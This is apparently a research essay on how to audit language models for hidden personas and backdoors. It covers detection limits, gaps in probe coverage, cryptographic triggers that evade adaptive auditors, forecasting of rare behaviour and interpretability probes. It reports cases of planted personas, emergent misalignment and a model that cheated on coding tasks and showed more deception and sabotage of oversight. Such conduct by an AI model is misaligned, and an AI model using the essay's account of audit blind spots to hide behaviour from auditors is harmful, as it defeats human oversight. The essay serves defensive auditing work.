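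This remedy does not measure the part of a leak's gain that carries over to the rewordings. The interval is for the advantage on the published wording, which does not include that part however large *r* is.

For a persona audit, the auditor can vary whatever the planted personas are most likely to have made too easy. In the invented audit, that might be how well the grader recognises the persona:

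| Share of the real persona's replies that the grader recognises | Detection limit with hand-checking | Detection limit with unchecked flags | Detection rate at an expression rate of 2.7%, unchecked flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80%, as in the tests | 0.75% | 2.7% | 95% |
| 60% | 1.0% | 3.6% | 84% |
| 40% | 1.5% | 5.4% | 58% |
| 20% | 3.0% | 11% | 23% |

If an auditor publishes the whole table, readers can choose the row that matches how subtle a persona they are worried about. The first row is enough for a crude villain, but the third is a better starting point for a persona that gives slightly slanted financial advice. The hand-checking column assumes that the people checking the flags keep every genuine one, which becomes less likely as the persona gets subtler.

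Differences between kinds of planted persona suggest how wide the range should be. The detection rate of the best AuditBench tool fell from about 85% on document-trained models to about 31% on chat-trained ones, although the 14 behaviours and the underlying model were the same. An auditor can make a similar comparison by developing the audit on one kind of planted persona and measuring its detection rate on another. The auditor can then treat the drop as the minimum to allow for when applying the audit to a real persona, which may be even less familiar.

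Auditors can also detect some failures of carry-over directly. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* requires a check that nobody can tell the seen test items from the unseen ones just by reading them. Its first six comparisons failed this check because the seen and unseen texts came from different sources, and a simple classifier could separate them almost perfectly without consulting the audited model. The equivalent for personas would be to give a reader replies from planted and clean models to questions unrelated to the persona. If the reader can pick out the planted models, the audit may have been detecting signs of the training rather than the persona. This is a realistic concern, because even the benign models in Anthropic's saboteur exercise behaved noticeably worse than Anthropic's released models. Passing the check removes one reason for doubt, but it cannot prove that the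 detection rate carries over.

A detection rate measured on planted personas tends to overestimate the rate for an unfamiliar one. Researchers can plant only personas they have thought of, they keep the models in which the persona clearly took hold, and they improve their tools until the tools find it. Each step favours personas that are easier to detect. The true rate could still be higher than the measured one, because a real persona could be more blatant than any the researchers planted, and models trained hard to conceal a behaviour may be harder to audit than most models that acquire one by accident. But an auditor who has found nothing has no evidence that any persona the model has is a blatant one.

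Outside auditors of closed models generally cannot obtain matched controls, as *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* points out for contamination audits, and without these they cannot measure their method's sensitivity on the model they are auditing. To audit a commercial model for hidden personas, an outsider will usually have to plant personas in an open model and measure the detection rate there. That rate then has to carry over from one model to another as well as from planted personas to real ones, so the auditor should allow for a wider range of possible detection rates than the developer would need.

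## Why an unfamiliar persona can escape the probe set

An auditor who allows for a subtle persona and a weak grader still assumes that some probes would bring the persona out. If none would, the audit flags the model no more often than it would flag a clean one. Such gaps in coverage can differ widely between audits of the same model.

### One model and three probe sets

Suppose the model in the invented audit has a persona that shows in 60% of its replies about inheritance disputes and in no others. Three auditors each send it 500 probes. They use the same grader, which catches 80% of the replies that show the persona, so a probe about an inheritance dispute produces a genuine flag 48% of the time.

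| Probes about inheritance | Replies showing the persona, on average | Detection rate if the alarm needs 10 unchecked flags | Detection rate if one confirmed case suffices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 3 | 1.8 | 10% | 86% |
| 0 | 0 | 3% | 0% |

With three probes on the topic, the grader has a 14% chance (0.52³) of missing the persona every time, so people who read every flag will find it 86% of the time. If nobody reads the flags, the expected 1.4 genuine ones are added to about five false ones, and the total rarely reaches 10. With no probes on the topic, the 3% is the false-alarm rate, and careful readers would remove those false alarms too. Reaching a 95% detection rate takes five probes about inheritance if people check the flags by hand, and about 20 if they don't.

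All three auditors would calculate the same detection limits, 0.75% with hand-checking and 2.7% without, because the calculation depends on the number of probes and not on their subjects. Each auditor's limits are correct, but they apply only to that auditor's own probes. The persona's expression rate is 6% on the first probe set, 0.36% on the second and zero on the third.

### Why the gaps tend to fall on unfamiliar personas

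Most auditors start from a list of known concerns, such as flattery, deception or dangerous medical advice. They write probes for each item, tell the grader what to look for, and test the audit by planting personas that match the list. This is reasonable, but a persona missing from the list will also be missing from the probes, the grading instructions and the test of the audit.

The measured detection rate then covers only the topics that the probe set covers. Suppose an audit finds 95% of personas planted from its own list, but half of the personas that models acquire by accident show only on topics outside the list. The detection rate for accidental personas is then about 49%, because the audit finds 95% of one half and flags only 3% of the other, which is its usual false-alarm rate. The judges that Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr tested did worse when nobody described the behaviour to them,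 so the grader would probably also do worse on the unlisted half.

Several documented cases would have been hard to list in advance. In a 2025 paper on "weird generalization", Betley and co-authors trained GPT-4.1 on 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 questions with answers that fit Hitler's biography, such as Wagner for a favourite composer. All 90 questions included an instruction to put the answer between a start marker and an end marker. According to Dubiński and colleagues, the trained model calls itself ChatGPT and behaves well until a prompt contains that instruction, and then it acts as Hitler.

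Dubiński's team tried to prevent this by adding a system prompt to the training examples, "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", to give the model a harmless explanation for the odd answers. They asked the trained models for their names, using the original answer format. With no system prompt, models trained without the extra instruction named Hitler in 31% of replies, while seven of the ten models trained with it did so in 1% or less. When the researchers put the instruction back, the rate was close to 100%, and the average rate was also substantial under the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters". To find this persona, an auditor would have to combine an unusual answer format with a remark about roleplay, and nothing in either suggests Hitler. If one probe in a hundred had the format and one in a hundred independently had such a remark, only one in 10,000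 would have both.

Dubiński's team also revisited a published negative result. The original paper on emergent misalignment reported no broad misalignment in models trained on insecure code that users had requested for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. The team trained GPT-4.1 on the same data and also found almost no misalignment with the standard questions. But when they added a note that the answers were for class materials, the models gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with the same note, so the note alone does not explain the result. The effect was not clear in GPT-4o, where the rate was only 0.3%.

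A quirk in a released product went unnoticed for similar reasons. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models began to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. The company had unknowingly rewarded such metaphors while training an optional "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's replies but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, making them nearly 80 times as common there as elsewhere. Complaints from users and staff revealed the habit, which no evaluation had flagged. This verbal tic was mostly harmless, but to find it an auditor would have needed to test for mentions of goblins, ideally with the Nerdy personality switched on.

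Even a small, deliberate change to a model can have side effects that nobody would think to list. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, changed ten facts stored in a Llama model. One edit made Tirana, the capital of Albania, the city where Abel Seyler was living when he died. Afterwards, the model often described entertainers as political figures, many with links to Albania or the Soviet Union. A conventional yes-or-no personality test showed almost no change.

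### How many kinds of prompt reveal a persona

The same researchers measured how much the choice of prompts matters. For each of 36 traits, from narcissism to an interest in maths, they wrote a group of prompts asking the model whether it would make various statements about that subject. They then told one copy of a small Gemini model to answer like someone with one of the traits, and sent every group of prompts to this copy and an unmodified one.

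For each group, GPT-5 read 20 pairs of replies and described how the two copies differed. A second model used the description to judge which copy had written each of 80 new replies, and the description counted as validated only if those judgements were significantly more accurate than chance. A third model decided whether the validated description named the trait. The third model agreed with one human rater 77% of the time and with another 83% of the time, and the two raters agreed with each other 77% of the time.

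Almost all of the 35 groups about other traits led to a validated difference of some kind, but on average only 65% of them revealed the trait itself. The share ranged from 10% for opposition to LGBTQ rights to 88% for a desire to influence the world. The choice of trait accounted for 81.5% of the variation in these results, and differences between repeated runs accounted for 0.7%.

At least one of the 35 groups revealed the trait in every run, so an auditor who used them all would have missed nothing. An auditor who picked five groups at random would miss a trait less than 1% of the time if 65% of the groups reveal it, but more than half of the time if only 10% do. The conditions were also easy, because the traits came from an open instruction that applied to every prompt and the researchers had an otherwise identical model for comparison.

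Six traits appeared in fewer than half of the groups, and Pope and colleagues suggest two reasons. The model seemed to resist playing an opponent of LGBTQ rights or of immigration, so it expressed those personas only weakly. It expressed the other four (atheism, support for gun rights, the view that abortion should be illegal and a wish to be more intelligent) only when the prompt touched on a related subject.

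Using more probes helps an auditor find a weakly expressed persona, but finding a narrowly elicited one requires probes on the right topic. Suppose a weakly expressed persona appears in 0.5% of replies to any prompt. The invented audit with hand-checking would find it 87% of the time with 500 probes and 98% of the time with 1,000. The inheritance persona is narrowly elicited, so even a million probes about other topics would never find it, while five about inheritance would find it 96% of the time.

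Pope and colleagues are more pessimistic about weakly expressed personas, which they think are unlikely to be found with any prompts. That is true if the model never expresses the persona, but if it does so even rarely, sampling enough replies will eventually produce examples. The researchers did not test whether more replies would have helped. They also report that prompts on the trait's own subject revealed it more than 99% of the time, so the persona opposed to LGBTQ rights must have been visible in answers about LGBTQ rights. That makes it look narrowly elicited too.

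Some groups of prompts were much better probes than others. Prompts about wanting a large following revealed 95% of the other traits, and prompts about political conservatism revealed 41%. An auditor who can run only a few prompts could start with the most revealing groups, but a ranking based on these 36 traits may not hold for an unfamiliar persona.

Pope and colleagues also compared a Llama model with a version that others had trained to forget Harry Potter. They found no validated differences using 135 groups of personality prompts, but about ten using 50 groups of unfinished sentences from Wikipedia. The altered model more often left blanks, got people's roles wrong or gave vague answers. These differences were small, with an average score of 0.59 for telling the models apart, where guessing would score 0.5. The researchers reasonably take the zero as a sign that their method doesn't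 invent differences. But an auditor who had used only the personality prompts would have got a negative result from all 135 groups, even though the altered model had measurable side effects.

### Leaving out a whole family

Planted personas can reveal gaps in coverage only if some of them fall outside the list used to write the probes. An auditor can arrange this by sorting the known personas into families and removing one family, such as everything to do with religion, from the list. People who have not seen the removed items then write the probes and grading instructions, and the auditor runs the audit on planted personas from the removed family. The auditor repeats this process for each of the other families.

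Suppose there are eight families of five personas each. With every family on the list, the audit finds 38 of the 40 personas. When each persona is tested with its own family left off the list, the audit finds 14. The detection rate falls from 95% to 35%, and the lower rate is the better guide to an unfamiliar persona. It is a rough guide because personas in a family tend to be found or missed together, which makes the effective sample size closer to eight than to 40.

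The experiment with the 36 traits comes close to this test but is less strict. When Pope and colleagues told the model to be a Buddhist, they excluded the prompts about Buddhism from the count but kept those about Taoism, Hinduism and other religions. Anyone with their full results could run the stricter version by excluding the prompts about all religions when scoring a religious persona. The 65% would presumably fall, though nobody has published the figure.

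The result depends on how the auditor groups probes into families. Grouping them by subject tests only whether the audit can cope with a new subject, but a persona's trigger can also be a format. In one of Dubiński's experiments, GPT-4.1 models were trained on a set of examples that was 90% insecure code and 10% harmless chat. They gave misaligned answers to at most 2.1% of ordinary questions, but to 43.3% of the same questions when asked to format the answer as a Python string. The auditor should therefore also leave out families of conditions, such as all probes that ask for an unusual format, all those in which users say who they are, or all long conversations. The exercise should use the same search method as the real audit, because in AuditBench fixed starting scenarios worked better for some behaviours and free questioning for others.

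Even in a strict test, the left-out family is one that somebody has thought of, so the lower detection rate may still be too high for personas nobody has thought of.

### Estimating how many kinds remain unseen

Good–Turing estimation uses the findings themselves to judge how much is still undiscovered. Alan Turing devised the method during his wartime codebreaking, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953 as a way to estimate how common unseen species are. If an auditor has made *N* independent findings, and *N*₁ kinds of behaviour have turned up exactly once, then

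$$P(\text{next finding is of a new kind}) \approx \frac{N_1}{N}.$$

Suppose an auditor has 40 independent findings, and eight kinds have appeared only once. The chance that the next finding will be of a new kind is about 8/40, or 20%. This estimate comes from treating each finding in turn as if it were the next one. Eight of the 40 would be new, because their kinds don't appear among the other 39.

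The estimate is rough because there are so few findings. If four kinds appeared exactly twice, the usual large-sample formula gives a 95% interval from about 1% to 39%. The 20% also does not measure the share of kinds that remain unseen, because the next new finding could come from one fairly common kind or from any of a hundred rare ones. A related 1984 formula by the statistician Anne Chao, *N*₁²/(2*N*₂), gives an approximate minimum for the number of unseen kinds. *N*₂ is the number of kinds seen exactly twice. With four such kinds, the formula gives 64/8, or eight more kinds.

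The Good–Turing estimate depends on how the auditor counts findings. Ten flagged replies to versions of the same template are closer to one finding than to ten. Treating flattery and agreement with mistaken users as one kind of behaviour instead of two can reduce the number of kinds seen only once. The auditor also must not steer the search away from kinds of behaviour already found. Pope and colleagues' software has an option that periodically lists the themes already covered and tells the model to describe something else. This is useful for getting variety, but it makes repeat findings artificially rare and so inflates the estimate.

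The estimate applies only to further findings from the same source of prompts. If the model writing an auditor's prompts never mentions inheritance, the inheritance persona can't contribute to the findings, and the estimate could fall to zero while the persona remains. Even rewording the prompts can make an earlier measurement less useful. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, studied how openly requested personas shift a model's answers. In all six pairs of models tested, newly estimated patterns predicted answers to the reworded prompts better than patterns rescaled from the old prompts did.

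The method gives no estimate after a completely negative audit, because *N*₁ and *N* are both zero. An auditor can still use it across a series of audits, or in an open investigation that has already found various minor faults.

### The number of prompts needed to meet a rare condition

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, works out how many random prompts an auditor needs to be reasonably sure of meeting a rare condition. The reasoning is the same as for the zero-count bound, applied to meeting the condition and not to seeing the persona. If a fraction ε of the test prompts meet the condition, then to bring the chance of missing it down to η, it is enough to use

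$$m \ge \frac{\ln(1/\eta)}{\varepsilon}$$

prompts. If one prompt in a thousand meets the condition, the auditor will wait 1,000 prompts on average for the first one. It takes 2,996 prompts for a 95% chance of meeting the condition and 4,606 for a 99% chance. If the persona then shows in 60% of replies and the grader catches 80% of those, a 95% chance of a genuine flag takes about 6,240 prompts.

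Srivastava also calculates how wrong an auditor could be when, as in Kaur's extreme case, a condition is rare in testing but common in use. Suppose two models reply identically unless a prompt meets a certain condition, in which case one always does harm and the other never does. If 0.1% of test prompts and half of users' prompts meet the condition, the models' harm rates in use are 50% and 0%. There is a 61% chance that none of 500 test prompts meets the condition, which leaves the auditor with no evidence about which model it is. Any estimate of the harm rate in use is then wrong by at least 25 percentage points on average over the two models. Multiplying 25 by 0.61 gives an expected error of at least 15 points for at least one of the models.

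Srivastava's general formula for this minimum error is

$$\frac{\delta L}{4}(1-\varepsilon)^m,$$

where δ is the share of users' prompts that meet the condition and *L* is the extra harm when they do. It gives 7.6 points in this example, half the direct calculation, because one step of the proof is looser than it needs to be. The paper is a single-author preprint, and another of its proofs still contains an abandoned calculation, but readers can check the results used here in a few lines.

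### Adaptive questioning and how well real personas hide

An auditor who reads each reply before writing the next prompt can follow up anything odd. Whether that helps depends on how the trigger condition is built. Srivastava constructs a condition that makes following up useless, in which a random function makes each possible prompt a trigger with probability ε. The auditor then learns nothing from one prompt about whether another is a trigger. However the auditor chooses 500 prompts, the chance that at least one of them is a trigger is at most 500ε, which is 50% if ε is 0.001.

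This construction can hide only a little harm, however. Because the function spreads triggers evenly over all prompts, users will on average encounter them as rarely as the auditor does. With 500 prompts, the proof guarantees an error of only about a hundredth of a percentage point in the estimated harm rate.

Srivastava uses cryptography to construct a condition that an adaptive auditor can't find but users meet constantly. Here, the model does harm only when two parts of a prompt match under a secret function, and someone who holds the key supplies matching prompts once the model is in use. An auditor without the key, and with realistic computing power, has almost no chance of producing a match. The proof assumes that suitable one-way functions exist, which most cryptographers believe but nobody has proved. It also assumes that the auditor can't compute the secret function, because an auditor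 able to compute it would find triggers immediately.

That describes a deliberate backdoor, which ordinary training seems unlikely to produce by accident. Srivastava says the worst-case results do not imply that typical models behave this way, and leaves open whether adaptive questioning does better on less extreme models.

Real conditions often seem to have structure that an auditor can use. Some of the models with the Hitler persona also responded to system prompts that shared only a few words with the one from training, and the fish-recipe model reacted to several sea-related subjects. After one strange reply, an auditor could vary the prompt, see which changes make the behaviour more or less frequent, and gradually narrow down the condition.

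Until a probe draws a strange reply, the auditor has no lead to follow, so it helps most to try something new with each probe. Suppose the inheritance persona's topic was equally likely to be any of 1,000, and that people check every flag. An auditor with 500 probes finds the persona 24% of the time by trying 500 topics once each, but only 9.6% of the time by trying 100 topics five times each.

A persona may also appear outside its main topic. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) compared how often fine-tuned models showed a trained behaviour in the subject area where they had learned it and in others. For each pair of areas, the two rates followed roughly the same line across model families and sizes once they were converted to a scale based on the bell curve. Adjusting the usual training settings generally could not reduce the spread without also reducing what the model learned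 in the original area. As OpenAI's goblins became more common during training in replies with the Nerdy personality, they also increased by nearly the same proportion in replies without it.

If the persona also appeared in just 0.5% of replies on other topics, the auditor who asked nothing about inheritance would be as likely to find it as to find the weakly expressed persona.

But not every learned behaviour appears often enough outside its training context for an audit to detect it. The fish-recipe model behaved well on every generic question, perhaps because the harmless recipes in its training taught it when to behave normally. Dubiński and colleagues point out that realistic training also mixes a few bad examples with many good ones. The *Persona Generalization* result covers only training that updates the whole model, and a behaviour that appears at a predictable rate can still be too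 rare to detect.

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) propose an explanation for why some trained behaviours spread to other prompts and others don't. They trained 120 models, using two base models, four behaviours (such as mentioning goblins) and 15 system prompts. For each, they compared how strongly the behaviour appeared under the training prompt and under other prompts. Before training, they measured how far each system prompt moved the model's internal activity from its default state. The further a prompt moved it, the more the behaviour tended to be confined to that prompt, with average correlations of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B. In their account, training under an ordinary prompt changes a default persona that influences the model everywhere, while training under an unusual prompt mostly changes a local one.

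If that is right, generic probes are most likely to miss behaviour that a model learned under unusual instructions. The correlations leave about half of the variation unexplained in one model and two thirds in the other, so an auditor cannot predict from the distance alone which behaviours will stay hidden. Zhao and colleagues also propose a training method that keeps unwanted behaviour from spreading beyond its original context. Developers who use it have even more reason to include the original training prompts among their probes, because any behaviour that remains may appear only in response to those prompts. An outside auditor who has not seen them has to guess what they are.

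## Lowering the detection limit with stronger searches

An auditor can lower the detection limit by sending more probes, but the number needed rises quickly. In the invented audit with hand-checking, 500 probes give a limit of 0.75%, and a limit of one reply in 100,000 would take about 375,000 probes. Even then, the audit would miss a persona whose trigger never came up. Researchers have developed several stronger searches, each of which addresses a different step between the probe and the flag.

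| Method | What it improves | What the auditor still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting from the most productive prompts | detection when *e* is too low for single replies to show the persona | prompts of the right kind |
| Sampling from an altered model | estimates of a very low *e* for a given prompt | the model's weights and a way to make the behaviour more common |
| Limited-parameter fine-tuning | detection when *a* is zero because no probe contains the trigger | a named behaviour and a control |
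| Measuring internal activity | detection when no reply shows the persona, or the grader misses it | the model's weights and a reference for normal activity |

### Forecasting from the most productive prompts

Two prompts can both draw a clean reply even though one of them elicits the persona once in 50 tries and the other once in a billion. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, therefore estimate each prompt's elicitation probability, *p*, which is the chance that a reply to that prompt shows the behaviour. They then use the highest values to forecast how high *p* would go among far more prompts:

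1. Estimate *p* for every prompt in the test set.
2. Convert each *p* to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln *p*), which spreads out the very small probabilities.
3. Take the ten highest scores and work out what share of prompts score at least that high. Among 1,000 prompts, the share is about 1 in 1,000 for the top score and 1 in 100 for the tenth.
4. Fit a straight line to the logarithms of those shares, ln(share) = *c* − *d*ψ.
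5. Extend the line to a share of 1 in *n*, where *n* is the larger number of prompts. The forecast score is (*c* + ln *n*)/*d*, which converts back to a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. The highest values from many distributions follow one of three patterns, and one of these, the Gumbel, gives a straight line on this scale. Jones and colleagues have no proof that language models follow this pattern, but their data often fit it.

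Suppose one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least one in a million (10⁻⁶), and one in 1,000 has at least one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it follows a straight line on a log-log plot, it shrinks by another third with every tenfold increase in prompts, so the forecast for the highest probability is about 0.2% among 10,000 prompts and 1.7% among 100,000. An auditor who collected one reply to each of the first 1,000 prompts would almost certainly not have seen the behaviour.

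The main experiments concerned instructions for making 19 dangerous substances. A language model wrote 100,000 prompts for each substance, and the researchers calculated the probability that the tested model would answer each prompt with one particular sentence. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, rising to 86% when they used 900 prompts to forecast for 90,000. It was too low 34% of the time, which is the more dangerous error for an auditor because it understates the risk. A simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores was too low 72% of the time.

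The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the overall 72% that fell within a factor of ten, the rest must have been wrong by more than three orders of magnitude on average. An auditor should treat a single forecast as a rough warning.

A persona has no single telltale sentence, so two smaller experiments are more relevant here. In one, the researchers checked at least 100 replies to each of 10,000 prompts for a keyword, and the average forecasting error fell to a factor of about 1.5. In the other, they wrote 100,000 system prompts that gave the model various jobs and personalities, then asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. When no system prompt in the test set had made the bad answer more likely than not, forecasts of that answer's highest probability were again off by a factor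 of about 1.5. Jones and colleagues caution that multiple-choice answers may not reflect how a model behaves in open conversation.

These forecasts rely on the later prompts coming from the same source as the tested ones. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, show that when the tested prompts lack a rare kind that users do send, the highest scores describe only the common kinds, and the forecast can be far too low. With real user prompts marked as toxic, it underestimated the highest probability of an offensive opening word for all eleven models they tested. They also point out that if a model's scores on common prompts carry little information about its scores on rare ones, no forecasting method can correct for this. For example, if no probe mentions inheritance, the ten highest scores all come from other subjects, and the line gives no information about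 the persona that appears only in inheritance disputes.

Their remedy is to train the model until forecasts about it become accurate. In two artificial test settings, this reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60. A developer could do this before release, but an outside auditor usually could not. The training also has to include the rare kinds of prompt, so it helps little against a trigger that nobody has thought of.

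### Making a rare reply common

Forecasts require good estimates of very small probabilities, and getting them by repeated sampling takes a lot of compute. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, use importance sampling instead. They shift a model's internal activity in a direction associated with harmful answers and sample replies from this altered version. To correct for the change, they weight each harmful reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one.

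Suppose the altered model gives a certain bad reply one time in ten and the original gives it one time in 100,000. Among 500 samples from the altered model, about 50 are bad, and each is counted as 0.0001, the ratio of the two rates. These add up to about 0.005, and dividing by 500 gives the original model's rate of one in 100,000. Sampling the original model directly would take 100,000 replies on average to find one bad reply.

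The method matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 were enough for probabilities around one in 10,000. It also showed how much a prompt's wording matters. When Angell and colleagues had another model reword a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes in 25 ways, the chance of a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B rose from about one in eight million to 28% for the most effective version. An auditor who finds a prompt with an unusually high elicitation probability should therefore try rewording it before moving on.

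They also accurately forecast the worst case among new prompts from 30% of their reworded questions. But they apparently split the rewordings at random, so nearly every question would have had versions in both groups. This is an easier test than forecasting for new subjects.

This works only if the grader is extremely accurate. The altered model gives clean replies less often than the original does, so a clean reply that the grader flags by mistake typically gets a weight of 1 or more. One such mistake among 500 samples would raise the estimate in the example from one in 100,000 to at least one in 500, so people would need to read the flagged replies with the largest weights.

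The altered model also has to misbehave in the same ways as the original. If it doesn't, the estimate can be very unstable, a problem that Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) call under-coverage in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*. For example, if an auditor alters a model to behave like a crude villain, its samples may include almost no replies from a courteous persona that gives bad advice, and the estimate will usually be too low. Yang and colleagues' method trains the altered model to produce the rare event without needing examples of it, and they used it to estimate probabilities as low as one in a billion. Their models were small, with at most 2.6 billion parameters, and many of the events were simple, such as the presence of particular tokens.

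Both methods require the model's weights. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only the model's replies. It scores each reply for severity, keeps the prompts that drew the most severe replies, makes small changes to those prompts and repeats. If each of three rounds keeps the top tenth, and a fifth of the final group crosses the severity threshold, the estimated probability is 0.1³ × 0.2, or one in 5,000. The paper estimates the probability of excessively long replies with as few as 200 evaluations, including for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

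This works because length increases gradually, so fairly long replies can guide the search towards very long ones. A persona that is either fully present or absent produces no intermediate results to guide the search. The probability also applies only to the artificial prompts that the method generates, and Eshra and colleagues warn against reading it as an estimate of how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

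### Training a small part of the model

*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* describes a method that does not require the trigger. The auditor writes blatant examples of a suspected behaviour and trains the model on them, but updates only a small random share of the parameters. A model that already has the behaviour under some condition should need little change to show it everywhere, while a model without it should have to learn it from scratch. The two cannot be told apart if the share is so small that neither learns anything, or so large that both learn quickly.

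The auditor tests the model during training, typically every 100 steps, and compares its progress with a control. The control can be another model trained on the same examples or the same model trained on an unrelated behaviour. Some behaviours are harder to learn than others, so researchers often divide the model's score by the score it reaches when they update all its parameters.

The researchers first tried this on the five pairs of planted and control models that ten prompting tricks had failed to tell apart. The planted models' trigger was an implication that nobody would review the replies, and the training examples never contained it. Even so, when the researchers updated 5% of the parameters, every planted model came to show its behaviour more strongly than its control did. The gap was generally widest when they updated 3% to 10% of the parameters, but for a model that left tasks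 unfinished it was widest at 10% to 50%.

The researchers then removed the control models and trained each planted model on all five behaviours. Four models learned their own behaviour almost as well with 5% of the parameters as with all of them, and learned the other behaviours much less well. The fifth, which left tasks unfinished, learned even its own behaviour poorly, so an auditor without a control model could have wrongly cleared it.

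The method also separated the seven AuditBench models that had passed the earlier screen for clear behaviour from the ordinary Qwen3-14B. The training examples only resembled the hidden behaviour. For the model that opposes AI regulation, the examples dismissed internal safety checks and called for the rapid release of powerful systems. This result is encouraging because an auditor will rarely guess a behaviour exactly. But the models were less well matched than in the five original pairs, because the control had not gone through the AuditBench models' extra training. Part of the difference could therefore come from that training and not from the hidden behaviour.

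The researchers also tested behaviours that nobody had planted. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run computer code when it has no means of doing so. An earlier large-scale search had found prompts that trigger this, but none that make the model lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. After training on 5% of the parameters, the model's score for invented code runs was 0.64 of the score it reached with full training. For each of the other two behaviours, the figure was 0.00. (In this test, the 5% refers to a small set of added weights, known as a LoRA adapter, and not to the whole model.)

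Safety training may explain this difference, since it may make a model slower to learn abuse or drug promotion whether or not some rare prompt triggers them. Testing the same behaviour in several models avoids this problem. The researchers compared Gemma3-27b-it, which expresses apparent distress in long conversations, with two models that do not. Gemma recovered the behaviour with 15% to 25% of the adapter's parameters, but the other two models did not.

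The method removes the need to guess the trigger, but the auditor still has to name a candidate behaviour, so a persona whose behaviour nobody has thought of will stay hidden. A positive result also does not reveal the trigger. The experiments on the five planted models took about 18 minutes per run on one high-end graphics processor, so testing 100 candidate behaviours three times each on a model and its control would take about 176 hours, and far longer for a large commercial model. Trying several parameter shares for each behaviour also increases the chance of a false alarm, unless the auditor chooses the share in advance.

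The researchers did not measure false-positive or false-negative rates, and they did not compare the method with others in a realistic audit. The method may be better than ordinary probing with the same time and money, but nobody has shown that yet.

### Measuring internal activity

A model's internal activity can change before its replies do. In their work on emergent misalignment, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to break this activity down into about 2.1 million separate features. Among these they identified "misaligned persona" features, including a "toxic persona" feature that responds strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters.

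The team trained GPT-4o on mixtures of good and bad examples and measured the feature and the model's behaviour on 44 questions. The feature was already substantially more active with 5% bad examples, although the misalignment score was still 0%. The score rose above zero only at 25% bad examples for health advice and 75% for code.

That result could mean that the persona was present but too rare or too narrowly triggered for the 44 questions to reveal, or that the feature registered a change too small to affect any reply. A second case is stronger evidence that the main test missed real problems. A model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks also scored 0% on that test, and the feature was again more active. Other tests found that this kind of training had increased deception and sabotage of oversight.

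The feature also separated all the aligned models from all the misaligned ones in the main comparison. But the team had selected it because it became more active in many of those same misaligned models, so it could be less accurate on new models. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) provide some independent support. They found that training four open-weight models on misaligned data strengthened features related to deception, manipulation and sarcasm and weakened those related to the assistant's identity.

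An auditor looking for an unfamiliar persona would not know which feature to watch. Wang's team tried ranking features by how much their activity on the training examples had increased, without using any questions about misalignment. The toxic feature and three sarcastic ones were among the top 100, few enough for a person to review. The team acknowledges that this case was fairly easy because the behaviour was conspicuous, the training was brief, and they had a version of the model from before that training. An outside auditor may have only the finished model.

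Internal measurements can also become less reliable when the model takes on another persona. Researchers usually learn how a model represents a trait while it is acting as the ordinary assistant. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* repeated this step under other personas and found that the model represented the same trait, such as assertiveness, differently. These differences corresponded to differences in how well probes (simple classifiers that read the model's internal activity) worked. A probe that detects deception in the assistant could therefore miss it in a hidden persona, where an auditor most needs to detect it. Zhong (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, similarly reports that treating refusal as one fixed internal direction overlooks its dependence on persona.

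This weakness may be partly fixable. Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, had models play characters such as a whistleblower and a spin doctor, and used the internal differences between the characters to train classifiers for deception and sycophancy. These classifiers did better than ordinary ones on most datasets they weren't trained on, though some did worse on their training dataset. The experiments covered only two small Llama models. Some internal signals also seem to hold up when the context changes. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* found a direction in Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B that tracked which tasks a model preferred, even as prompts and situations changed those preferences.

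An auditor could also measure how far the model has moved from its usual character. Christina Lu and co-authors found that the main difference between personas inside several models was how closely each resembled the default assistant, a dimension they call the "Assistant Axis". The auditor could then look for replies far from the assistant's end of this axis without specifying a persona in advance. Ordinary role-play would presumably produce many false alarms, though, and a persona that closely imitates the assistant might go undetected.

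### Testing the new method itself

Each of these methods can also produce a negative result, such as a low forecast, slow learning or an inactive feature, so each needs the same tests with planted personas and clean controls as an ordinary audit.

The tests should target each method's likely weaknesses. For forecasting, some planted personas should have triggers that are missing from the prompts used to fit the line. For limited-parameter fine-tuning, some planted personas should have behaviours that only loosely resemble the training examples. The auditor should also decide before this fine-tuning how large a gap between a model and its control counts as a detection. For internal measurements, the clean controls should include models trained on harmless fiction about villains, because the toxic persona feature might respond to the villains even if the model behaves well.

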